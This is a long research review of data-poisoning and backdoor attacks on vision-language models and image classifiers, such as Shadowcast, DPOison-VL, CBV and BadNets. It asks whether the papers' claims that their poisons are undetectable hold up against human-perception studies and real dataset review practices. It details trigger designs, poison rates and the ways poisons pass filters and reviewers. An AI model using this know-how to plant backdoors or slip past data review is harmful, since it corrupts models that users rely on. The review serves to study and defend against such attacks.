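| Model | Without compression | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% |

The older M-Attack had a success rate of only 34% on Claude 3.7 after JPEG compression. Having an image generator redraw the picture was a far better defence than JPEG compression. It cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to between 6% and 8% at the stronger of two settings.

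An attacker could therefore keep the budget at 8/255 and use more poisons, more surrogates and sturdier perturbations instead, but this wouldn't necessarily keep visibility the same. JPEG weakens fine speckle more than coarse patterns, so a perturbation that survives compression is probably coarser and easier to see. Surviving a crop or a resize probably favours coarse patterns too. Of two poisons at 8/255, the sturdier one could then be much easier to spot.

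Extra surrogates needn't have this side effect. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) argues that a backdoor works if the altered data are statistically separate from the clean data, which depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and that this is why imperceptible triggers can succeed. Better surrogates may help the attacker find a more effective direction. The only evidence on visibility is the small comparison at 16/255, where people picked out pictures from M-Attack-V2 about as often as those from the much weaker M-Attack.

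## How papers on poisoning vision-language models support their claims of stealth

The training data of a vision-language model pair each image with text, such as a caption or a question and its answer, so an attacker who poisons the data must get both past a reviewer. Papers on such attacks describe their altered images as imperceptible, indistinguishable from the originals or natural-looking. But five of these papers, one from 2024 and four from 2026, include no test in which participants looked at the poisons and no comparison of different pixel budgets.

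### Shadowcast

Xu and colleagues describe Shadowcast as the first poisoning attack on vision-language models. In one task, they tried to make LLaVA-1.5, an open model, mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They perturbed photographs of Biden until their features matched those of Trump photographs, and wrote captions that named Biden. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these poisons and 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions. With 50 poisons, a poison rate of 1.4%, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of new, unaltered photographs. In a second task, the same number of poisons made it mistake a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light over 80% of the time.

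Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisons, the wording of the questions, the model used to compute the perturbations, and the cropping and compression of the training images, but they kept the pixel limit at 8/255. So we don't know whether 4/255 would have been enough, or whether 16/255 would have achieved the same result with fewer poisons.

One paper calls its poisons "undetectable by human inspection". Its evidence is clean and poisoned images printed side by side, two pairs for each of four tasks, which it describes as almost indistinguishable. But printing images at a small size hides fine noise for the same reason that shrinking an image file does, and eight chosen pairs can't show how the other poisons look.

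The paper does include a human evaluation, in which 11 participants completed 18 questionnaires of 30 items each. They rated the answers of clean and poisoned models for coherence, relevance to the image and agreement with the attacker's aim. The questionnaires used unaltered test images, so the participants never saw a poisoned image.

### Four papers from 2026

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacks direct preference optimization, a later stage of training in which the developer gives the model pairs of answers to the same question and trains it to make the preferred answer more likely. A poisoned example might show a blue car with the question "What color is the car?" and mark "blue" as a better answer than "red". The attacker perturbs only the image, within 8/255, and leaves the preference correct. Because of the perturbation, training on this example pushes the model towards calling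 *red* cars blue.

On Qwen3-VL-2B, the attack worked on 66.5% of red cars at a poison rate of 5%. At a rate of 2%, the model mistook Trump for Biden in 79.8% of cases and a red traffic light for a green one in 98%. Jian and Yang support their claim of stealth with sample pictures and average scores on several full-reference metrics. They also had GPT-6 Luna judge whether the altered pictures kept their meaning. They did some checks by hand, but of the model's answers rather than the pictures.

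In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) set no limit on how much the pixels of the poisoned images can change. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, redraws the most important part of each image to give it features of an image containing the trigger. The captions are unchanged. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger made four models report a dog instead of a person in 84% to 88% of cases.

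Guo and colleagues argue that perturbations under a norm limit leave visible specks in the background, and they show a Shadowcast poison as an example. However, they mention a "perturbation rate" of 0.1 for the earlier methods in their comparison. If this is an L-infinity limit on the 0-to-1 scale, it equals about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 limit that Xu and colleagues used for Shadowcast. The example may therefore be weak evidence of how visible Shadowcast's perturbations are at the lower limit.

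Guo and colleagues' own remedy leaves the background alone and concentrates the changes on the main subject, where viewers mostly look and so might notice them. Texture in the subject may hide the changes anyway, but the researchers support this only with sample pictures.

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) uses random grain as a trigger that makes the model answer a question the attacker chose instead of the user's. Tran and Nguyen say that an L-infinity limit keeps the grain imperceptible, but they don't state its value. They also point out that such grain occurs naturally in badly lit photographs, which is a reason people might ignore it even if they saw it. Their attacker trains and distributes the model, so no outside reviewer has to approve the training images. The grain would have to go unnoticed by people who handle pictures after the model is in use.

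Tran and Nguyen also argue that researchers have greatly overestimated the stealth of earlier attacks, by which they mean how well the attacks evade software. One of their defences deletes words that make an answer read unnaturally, which cut the success rate of an attack called TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8%. The result is useful, but it concerns what the poisoned model writes, not how its training images look.

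Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, use poisoning to protect people from being identified by a model that a stranger has fine-tuned on their photographs. Before posting the photographs, a person perturbs them within 8/255. The fine-tuned model identified the person in 94% of cases when none of the photographs were protected, still in 51% when 80% were protected, and in 2% when all were. Miao and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but report neither a similarity score nor a test with viewers.

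| Paper and attack | Pixel limit | Poison rate | Success | Evidence of visual stealth | People shown the poisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Shadowcast | 8/255 | 1.4% | Over 80% and over 95% on two tasks | Sample pictures | No |
| Jian and Yang, DPOison-VL | 8/255 | 2–5% | 66.5–98% on one model | Sample pictures; SSIM 0.87–0.90, PSNR 34 dB, LPIPS 0.15–0.24; an AI judge of content | No |
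| Guo and colleagues, CBV | None | 5% | 84–88% | Sample pictures; SSIM about 0.71, PSNR 23–24 dB, LPIPS 0.24–0.28 | No |
| Tran and Nguyen, Phantasia | L-infinity, value not stated | 50% | 13–73% on one model, by similarity to the intended answer | The limit itself | No |
| Miao and colleagues, DP²-VL | 8/255 | Up to 100% | Identification falls from 94% to 2% | The limit itself | No |

The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because each paper defines success differently and the tasks differ in difficulty. Guo and colleagues got a success rate of only 56% to 66% with Shadowcast on their own task. Jian and Yang's similar feature-collision attack on preference data, also at 8/255, succeeded in 2% to 12.5% of cases. Attacks with the same pixel limit can therefore range from nearly always working to hardly ever working.

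### Two meanings of "budget"

Several of these papers use "budget" for the number of poisons as well as for the size of the pixel change. In their section on sensitivity to the budget, Jian and Yang vary the poison rate from 1% to 8% but keep the perturbation at 8/255, so they do not test the effect of ε there. The "poisoning budgets" in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) are also poison rates, from 10% down to 0.1%. Duan and colleagues, who poison preference data for image generators, use the phrase in the same sense.

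Using fewer poisons makes them harder to find, but each one is as visible as before. Some work on backdoors does not require poisons to be very rare or very hard to see. The main experiments in *Test-Time Attention Purification* follow earlier studies in poisoning half of the training data. The three attacks it tests still succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases at a rate of 1%, but failed completely at 0.1%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of many kinds of trigger, keeps the rate to 5% or less.

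The trigger can also be plainly visible. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that pastes a square of random noise, for example 20 by 20 pixels, at a random place in each poisoned picture. Anyone viewing the picture at normal size would probably see the square. A limit of 8/255 is a real improvement on this, though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice the change.

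### What the reported scores establish

Jian and Yang report average PSNRs of 34.26, 34.42 and 34.43 dB, which add almost no information beyond the 8/255 limit. Random noise that fills the permitted range gives about 34.3 dB, so the perturbations are about as strong as random noise, with a typical change of just under 5/255. Jian and Yang penalized large changes to make the poisons stealthier, but the penalty doesn't seem to have made the poisons' perturbations much fainter than the random noise from which the computation started.

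SSIM does depend on the picture, but its average hides differences between areas. For grey noise of this strength that is unrelated to the picture, the SSIM formula gives about 0.71 in a perfectly flat area and close to 1 in busy texture. An average of 0.87 could therefore come from a photograph in which nearly half the area is flat and leaves the noise exposed, or from one with weak texture everywhere.

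The metrics don't even agree on which pictures changed most. Jian and Yang report these averages for their three tasks:

| Pictures | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.870 | 0.147 |
| Blue cars | 0.897 | 0.244 |
| Green traffic lights | 0.881 | 0.185 |

By SSIM, the car images are the closest to their originals and the portraits are the furthest away. LPIPS gives the opposite order. The two metrics therefore don't show which poisons a reviewer would catch first, and there are no human ratings to settle the question. Neither metric has a validated threshold for detection.

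CBV scores much worse, with a PSNR about 10 dB lower than DPOison-VL's, or roughly ten times the squared error. The typical change is 16 to 18 steps averaged over the whole picture, and it must be larger inside the redrawn region. Guo and colleagues reply that they want pictures to look natural rather than to resemble the originals, and that they report SSIM only for reference. This is fair, since a redrawn dog with slightly different fur may look ordinary to a reviewer.

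The paper claims that its poisons look natural but does not measure this. It also says they are far stealthier than those of all other methods, yet gives no scores for the other methods' images. The appendix reports that SSIM and LPIPS both stay "at high levels" as the number of generation steps grows, and concludes that the poisons are visually consistent with the originals, although a high LPIPS indicates that they look different.

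The same experiment compares attack strength with damage to the picture, which the other four papers do not do. As the number of generation steps increased, the success rate rose and then levelled off, while SSIM kept falling. Beyond that point, extra steps damaged the pictures further without making the attack more successful. Plotting success rate and SSIM against ε would show whether Shadowcast or DPOison-VL could work as well with a bound below 8/255.

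GPT-6 Luna's judgement covers only whether a picture still shows the same thing, so a picture of a blue car with obvious noise would also pass.

### Studies that did show people the poisons

Duan and colleagues tested a related attack on human viewers. Their poisoned pictures score close to those of DPOison-VL, with an SSIM of about 0.90, a PSNR above 35 dB and an LPIPS of 0.22 to 0.23. Annotators hardly ever flagged anything as anomalous, and they preferred the poisoned picture in about 92% of 120 pairs. This preference matters to the attacker because this version of the attack fails if honest annotators choose the other picture. But it is weak evidence that the noise was invisible, because the attack deliberately pairs each poisoned picture with an inferior one, and people can prefer a good picture with slight noise to a bad one without any.

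DPOison-VL's similar scores don't establish that its perturbations would also go unnoticed, because Duan and colleagues perturbed generated pictures, while Jian and Yang perturbed photographs. The 8/255 limit doesn't establish this either, since the share of perturbed pictures that people spotted in other experiments at that limit ranged from about a quarter to over 80%.

Researchers have also developed better ways to test whether people notice poisoned images. In *Megatron* (2024), an attack on image classifiers, volunteers first rated how similar each poisoned image looked to its clean original, and more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9 out of 5. Volunteers then had to say which picture in each shuffled pair was malicious. The second task was more informative because it forced people to choose, as did the test in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data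 Augmentation*.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hides logos in the training data of image generators, used a task closer to a reviewer's job. Participants saw 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, decided whether each was suitable for training, and marked any that looked manipulated. The same test could be run on Shadowcast's images and captions.

Cost is a weak reason for not testing stealth with people. Jian and Yang's main experiments took around 600 hours on high-end graphics processors. Renting that time would probably cost more than a test with people, which *SCOOTER* estimates at about £215.

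### The case for matching captions

Xu and colleagues could reply that focusing on faint noise overlooks how a reviewer checks training data for a vision-language model, which is by reading the text and looking at whether the picture fits. A reviewer would immediately reject an image of Trump with a caption about Biden, even if the pixels were unaltered. Poisoned text for a language model is also visible to anyone who reads it. A Shadowcast poison pairs a picture of Biden with an accurate caption about him, and a little grain gives the reviewer no obvious reason to reject it, because many harmless web photographs are grainy.

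*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) supports this view of the pixel limit's purpose. It ties the clean-label property to whether a person would assign the same label, and describes limits on perceptibility as a proxy for that. On this reading, a limit of 8/255 only has to keep Biden recognisable, which it surely does in a normal photograph.

This is the best argument for these attacks, and it is probably right that a wrong caption would give away more poisons than faint noise does. It makes it plausible that reviewers will accept a poisoned picture with its caption, but the papers make the stronger claim that the poisons are "undetectable by human inspection". That would require that people who look for alterations fail to find them, which matching captions can't establish. The argument also removes the reason for stopping at 8/255. If reviewers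 don't mind some grain, a larger limit might be just as safe for the attacker, and the only way to find out is to test different limits.

Researchers also disagree about whether Shadowcast is clean-label. Xu and colleagues say it is, because the text fits the image. Guo and colleagues class it with the dirty-label attacks, because the attacker writes the text and can't poison an existing pair by changing the image alone. NIST's definition, under which the attacker doesn't control the labels, favours Guo and colleagues. But if the caption is accurate, it makes no difference who wrote it to a reviewer who sees only the finished pair.

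The poisoned captions might be easier to notice when read together. Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the captions to stress the concept they wanted to plant. One caption praises a meal's fibre, vitamins and amino acids, and another calls a soccer game excellent for children's physical health. Each is unremarkable alone, but someone who reads many captions in a row might notice fifty of them in a set of about 3,500, or fifty pictures of the same politician. None of the five papers tests this.

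DPOison-VL could be even easier to find this way. Its clean data consist of 5,172 pairs of image descriptions and 7,111 pairs of answers to yes-or-no questions about objects. At a poison rate of 5%, the attacker adds about 614 pairs that ask what color a car is. A reviewer who sorted the data by question would see these pairs together. They also come from at most 232 photographs, so each photograph appears at least 2.6 times on average, apparently with a different perturbation each time. Subtracting one copy from another would expose the tampering, even without the original photograph. An attacker could avoid both problems by collecting more photographs and varying the questions, but limiting the pixel change to 8/255 solves neither problem.

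## Poisoned images that are visibly altered but arouse no suspicion

A reviewer who removes a poisoned image has first noticed something about it and then decided that it is a reason for removal. Roughly:

$$P(\text{removed}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{objected to, once noticed})$$

Attackers who keep to a pixel limit are trying to make people less likely to notice the change. They can also make people who do notice it less likely to be suspicious, by using a change that looks ordinary, such as a sticker, a pair of glasses or a photo filter. The change can then be far larger than 8/255. Most attacks of this kind plant a backdoor, and the visible change is the trigger.

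### Stickers, glasses and other objects

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors of US traffic signs on pictures that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The sticker was about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The detectors misclassified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but still recognised ordinary signs almost as well as a clean detector did. When the team stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, one detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

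A sticker on a road sign is not unusual, but a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit" would reveal the poisoning. This didn't matter in the attack Gu and colleagues studied, because the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished, so nobody else sees the training images. They did not test the images on human viewers.

A wrong label is harder to catch when it names someone the reviewer doesn't know. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) pasted purple sunglasses onto photographs of faces and labelled all of them as one person. They added 57 of these pictures to a collection of about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, and few reviewers would know that many people well enough to spot the wrong name. When shown faces wearing the same sunglasses, the trained model identified about 90% of them as that person.

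Five friends of the researchers posed in real sunglasses and reading glasses, and the poisons combined some of these photographs with digitally edited ones. With the sunglasses, 40 poisons were enough for complete success on two people, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. The reading glasses worked less well.

Chen and colleagues also tried fading the pasted glasses to 20% opacity in the training pictures and showing them at full strength only when using the backdoor. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures still gave a success rate over 90%, but with large black-framed glasses the rate was 7%. Judging by sample pictures, they considered the faded glasses hard to notice. Fading makes the glasses less noticeable, but it may also make them more suspicious to anyone who does notice, because a faint outline of sunglasses on a face looks abnormal and solid sunglasses don't.

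In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects instead of editing images digitally. A photograph taken with an object has no unaltered original, so there is no perturbation for a norm or similarity metric to measure. The table gives the success rates when a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned.

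| Object worn | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings are among the most ordinary objects on the list, but they were the weakest trigger. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to their position, because the networks rely mostly on the centre of the face. On DenseNet, the earrings also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 100% to 63%, which a developer would notice. The poisoned images were again labelled with the wrong person's name, and Wenger and colleagues didn't test whether viewers would object to them.

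An attacker may not need to take photographs. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), ImageNet already contains objects that often appear beside the things it labels, and an automated search can find them. Pictures containing these objects work as poisons once they are carefully relabelled. Their pixels are unchanged, so only the label can reveal the poisoning.

### Logos, warps and noise

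*Silent Branding Attack* uses an image generator to redraw a small part of each training picture so that a logo appears where one might plausibly be, such as on a backpack, in the style of the rest of the picture. The original caption stays unchanged and is still accurate, though it doesn't mention the logo. In the survey of 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, people rejected few of the poisoned ones, although all 25 contained the same logo. They easily spotted logos pasted in at random places.

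The attack needs many more poisoned pictures than the glasses did. On one of its two datasets, the trained generator put the logo into 45% of its pictures when every training picture contained it, 26% when half did and 11% when a quarter did. The attacker can poison fewer pictures by tying the logo to a phrase. With "4K, high quality" added to the captions of the poisoned pictures, poisoning 5% of the training pictures was enough for the logo to appear in 46% of pictures requested with that phrase.

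Another kind of edit warps the picture slightly. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts pixels along a smooth, wavy grid without adding a pattern. The attack succeeded at least about 99% of the time on four datasets, but it relabels the warped pictures and assumes that the attacker controls training. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) used it against CLIP, a newer model that matches pictures with text, after tuning on eight datasets. The attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of cases for classes in the tuning data and in 44% to 98% for other classes.

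Noise can pass as ordinary too, because many photographs are grainy. Chen and colleagues blended a fixed pattern of random noise into faces at 20% opacity, which moves a mid-grey value by up to 25 steps, about three times 8/255. With 115 mislabelled poisons, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when they showed the model the pattern at 50% opacity. Again judging by eye, they found the noise much harder to see than a cartoon cat blended in at the same strength. *Phantasia* also relies on noise looking like the grain of badly lit photographs. Compression damage would look at least as familiar, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers object to it in a poisoned dataset.

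### What people flag when they look for poisons

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the largest human study that includes visible poisons. They applied 20 published attacks, half of them backdoors, to six image datasets and collected 1,526 questionnaires of 20 items each. The participants were computer science students. A trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk had produced almost random answers, even for pairs of completely different pictures.

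Each participant did one of three tasks. The d-prime values below are calculated from the pooled rates, so they are approximate.

| Task | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image and its original look identical | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Call a single image benign or suspicious, with three clean examples on show | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Call a single image benign or suspicious, without examples | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

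In the last two rows, reviewers who didn't know the dataset caught more altered images only because they flagged more images overall. People who had seen three clean examples were better at telling altered images from clean ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these rows that reviewers who don't know a dataset are better than expected at catching altered images.

The clearest case of a visible change that arouses little suspicion is an Instagram filter called Nashville, which recolours the whole picture and changes pixel values by about 49 steps on average. People saw a difference in 98.6% of the filtered images when comparing them side by side with the originals, but when they saw a filtered image alone, they called it suspicious only 33% to 39% of the time. They were more suspicious of images with faint adversarial noise, flagging at least 49% of them, even though most of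 these images were changed by no more than 8/255.

However, people flagged the filtered images more often than unaltered ones, with a d-prime somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The study also can't show how many people saw the filter and thought it harmless. A warm tint is hard to recognise as a change without the original, so some people may not have noticed it.

Small patches did much worse at avoiding suspicion. People flagged 89% of them when judging single images with clean examples on display, and 93% in side-by-side comparisons. Several of these patches were black-and-white, four-by-four-pixel squares, often in thumbnails that the researchers had enlarged. The squares were less noticeable in larger photographs. A visible trigger needs an innocent explanation within the picture, which a Post-it note on a sign has and these squares lacked.

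Nguyen and Tran tested five kinds of trigger on traffic signs. They taught 40 people how the attacks work, then asked them whether each picture was genuine.

| Trigger | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| Blended picture | 98.6% | 10.1% |
| Stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 61.4% | 17.4% |

The stripe and reflection attacks keep the correct label, so they are the closest match here to a visible clean-label poison. The reflection trigger was designed to look natural, like a reflection in a window, but trained viewers caught nearly all of these pictures despite their correct labels. The images were tiny, though, and a reflection may look more convincing in a normal-sized photograph.

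The warp was the hardest alteration to detect, but d-prime was still about 1.2. Liu and colleagues' students flagged 18% of warped images with examples and 33% without, hardly more often than they flagged clean ones. Nguyen and Tran's participants most likely did better because they had learned what a warp looks like.

### SCOOTER's test of unrestricted attacks

An *unrestricted adversarial example* is one whose changes are not limited by a pixel norm, such as a street scene with a recoloured wall. Papers on these attacks often say that the results look natural, and *SCOOTER* tested this claim for six attacks. The attacks target a trained classifier instead of poisoning its training data, but the question is similar, namely whether a large change can look like part of a normal photograph.

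The study used 2,966 photographs from ImageNet that showed a single object and no obvious signs of editing. Three attacks changed colours and three used an image generator to redraw the picture. Recruits took a colour-blindness test and read an explanation of common edits, then had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The 346 people who passed and completed the study each rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person's altered pictures all came from one attack. Six further items tested whether participants were paying attention.

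An ordinary significance test would not have been enough, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. A small study could fail simply because it had too few participants. *SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test, in which the attacker has to show that the average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures differ by less than a tolerance:

$$-0.2 \le \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{modified}} \le 0.2$$

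The tolerance is based on how much raters disagree with one another. For each of the first three attacks, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 from the participants. The groups' average ratings of unaltered pictures differed from the overall average by up to about 0.19. A gap below 0.2 could therefore arise between two groups rating real photographs. The simulation also showed that 50 raters per attack were enough, whereas Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had planned on 690 in *How Real Is Real?*, an early outline of the project.

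All six attacks failed. The last two columns give the share of altered pictures that GPT-4o rated as modified and the share of attempts that fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Altered pictures | Unaltered pictures | Gap | GPT-4o | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% | 14% |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% | 31% |
| NCF (colour) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% | 92% |
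| DiffAttack (generator) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% | 45% |
| AdvPP (generator) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% | 8% |
| ACA (generator) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% | 43% |

None of them came close, since even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance. But AdvPP's average rating lies between "unsure" and "probably modified", so some of its pictures must have passed as real. Its pictures also made people less sure of the real photographs, which got lower ratings in that experiment than in any other. An attacker could keep only the most convincing pictures, but would have few to choose from, because AdvPP fooled the classifier with only 8% of the photographs. NCF fooled it with 92% but had the widest gap.

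GPT-4o, which rated each picture separately under similar instructions, mostly agreed with people about the four easiest attacks. It disagreed about AdvPP, which it rated +0.50 on average and people rated −0.52. Screening 400 million pictures would cost roughly $660,000, at about $0.0017 each. GPT-4o did not rate about 4% of the unaltered photographs as real, which would be about 17 million pictures at that scale.

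The six failures are weaker evidence about dataset review than they seem. The classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks probably needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary model. More importantly, the instructions told participants to count any edit as a modification, including Instagram filters and greyscale. More than 100 recruits failed the test with the six pairs, so those who remained were good at spotting edits. *SCOOTER* therefore measured whether people *notice* an edit without seeing the original. A dataset reviewer might notice the same edit and keep the picture, because filtered photographs are common on the web.

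### Ordinary to people, distinctive to the model

A backdoor trigger has to be rare in the clean data, so an attacker can't just pick the most common edit. If many clean pictures have the same filter and the correct label, the model learns to ignore the filter. Nguyen and Tran use this effect deliberately by adding pictures with random warps and correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to their own warp. A common trigger would also set off the backdoor by accident, which might expose it. In a test with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues checked that their trigger sat in a corner that was always dark in clean pictures.

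The two requirements can be met together. Chen and colleagues tried other sunglasses and reading glasses on their poisoned model, and none set off the backdoor, even though a reviewer would have seen them all as ordinary glasses.

Repetition is harder to avoid, because the model learns a trigger from its recurrence, and somebody who compares the pictures can find it the same way. In Chen and colleagues' collection, each person had about 470 photographs on average. Adding 57 poisons puts the same purple sunglasses in about one in nine pictures under the target's name. In Wenger and colleagues' smaller dataset, at a poison rate of 25%, roughly three quarters of the pictures under one name show the trigger object, mostly on other people's faces.

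*Silent Branding Attack* reports the same weakness. When GPT-4o judged pictures one at a time, it rejected poisoned ones about as often as originals. When it was shown several together and asked about the set, it could pick out the recurring logo, and after finding it in one picture, it kept finding it in later ones. A person could probably also spot the logo in pictures sorted by label or caption, but would be much less likely to if they saw the pictures one at a time in random order.

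## What human reviewers of image datasets can inspect

A visible perturbation reveals a poisoned image only if someone looks at it. In the largest datasets, people look at a small sample of the images at most. In smaller datasets, they may see every image, but their task is usually to describe it or to judge a text about it.

### Collections that software assembles

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. About 300 small cloud machines processed links from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, at roughly 3,300 to 5,000 links a second. Software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its text, and the software dropped pairs that scored below 0.28 for English or 0.26 for other languages. This step removed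 about 90% of 50 billion images. Other classifiers tagged watermarks and pornographic or otherwise offensive images. Schuhmann and colleagues inspected random samples, for instance to see what kind of pictures accompanied text in no identifiable language. They warn that harmful images are likely to pass the filters, and recommend the collection only for academic research.

None of these filters checks for altered pixels. A clean-label poison has a fitting caption, so there is no obvious reason for its CLIP score to fall below the cut-off. Feature collision might lower the score a little, because a photograph of Joe Biden altered to have the CLIP features of Donald Trump fits a caption about Biden less well. But the cut-off is meant to remove images whose captions have little to do with them, and a caption about one politician probably still fits an image with another politician's features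 well enough to pass.

At one second per image, a person would need about 1.6 million hours to look through LAION-5B, or about 800 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A thousand people could finish in ten months. At $6 an hour, which some image annotators earned in the 2010s, their wages would come to nearly $10 million. Looking at every image is therefore physically possible, but I would not expect anyone to pay for it.

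People who build instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests, also rely on checking samples. *FineVision* (2025) merged over 200 public datasets into one. Software did most of the conversion, and reviewers audited samples from each source to confirm that the original annotations had been preserved. Any poisoned data in a source would also carry over into the merged dataset, unless that source's own reviewers had caught it. According to *Evian* (2026), most methods for selecting instruction-tuning data still depend on coarse quality scores.

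### What annotators do with a picture

Annotators of smaller datasets often spend a long time on each picture. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) used three annotators per image, who each described it aloud for at least 60 seconds. The 22 annotators of *ImagenWorld* (2026), mostly graduate students, took 30 to 90 seconds for each judgement of a generated image. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) employed more than 50 people for two months to compare models' answers about images and videos. Questions with long answers took them over eight minutes each on average.

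Some checks take only a few seconds per item. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed millions of annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, workers judged 50 question-answer pairs, deciding whether each question was relevant to the image and whether the answer was right. This took them about three minutes, or 3.6 seconds per pair.

A fine-tuning set of 3,500 images, about the size of the clean set in the Shadowcast experiments, would take this long at each pace:

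| Pace | Time for 3,500 images |
|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds (Hata and colleagues) | 3.5 hours |
| 5 seconds (assumed, for a look at the pixels) | 4.9 hours |
| 30–90 seconds (*ImagenWorld*) | 29–88 hours |
| Three minutes in total (*Molmo and PixMo*) | 175 hours |
| Eight minutes (*MM-RLHF*, long answers) | 467 hours |

Five hours of inspection is less than a day's work, so a developer can't cite the dataset's size as a reason to skip it. Developers who have people write or compare answers already pay for far more time than that, but those people spend it on the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' annotators scored answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and faint noise in the image would not lower any of these scores.

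The tests annotators must pass also concern content. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a set of images labelled with emotions, admitted only 442 of 1,693 applicants. It occasionally asked them during the work whether a particular object was in the image, and it dropped people who made errors in more than 5% of their submissions. These checks are strict, but an annotator could pass all of them even if the images were full of visible grain.

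*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) had two trained annotators spot-check 200 instruction examples and 200 preference pairs. Both annotators agreed with the recorded preference in 80% of the pairs. A poisoned pair with a wrong preference could be mistaken for ordinary disagreement like that in the other 20%. A clean-label poison doesn't depend on such a mistake, since its recorded preference is correct.

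Published procedures describe time and instructions in much more detail than the size of the picture on the screen. *MEMO-Bench* (2024) is unusually specific, reporting that its 29 volunteers, who also rated image quality, worked on a monitor of 4,096 by 2,304 pixels. A 224-pixel image at its original size takes up about 5% of the width of such a screen, so eight-step speckle would be very hard to see unless the software enlarged the picture. Crowd workers use their own screens, so the visibility of the same poison can vary from worker to worker.

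### When almost every picture is fine

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched displays somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated this with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer.

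| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Missed when people could correct themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The first two columns of results give a d-prime of about 3.7 in every row. People could tell displays with tools from displays without them equally well throughout, but they became increasingly reluctant to answer "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted people's threshold a great deal but had no reliable effect on d-prime. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the published average may be too high.

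Fleck and Mitroff attribute many of the misses to haste, with people seeing the tool only after they had pressed the key. A "back" button in the reviewing software would let reviewers correct such slips easily. It would help less with a faint perturbation, which a reviewer may never have noticed.

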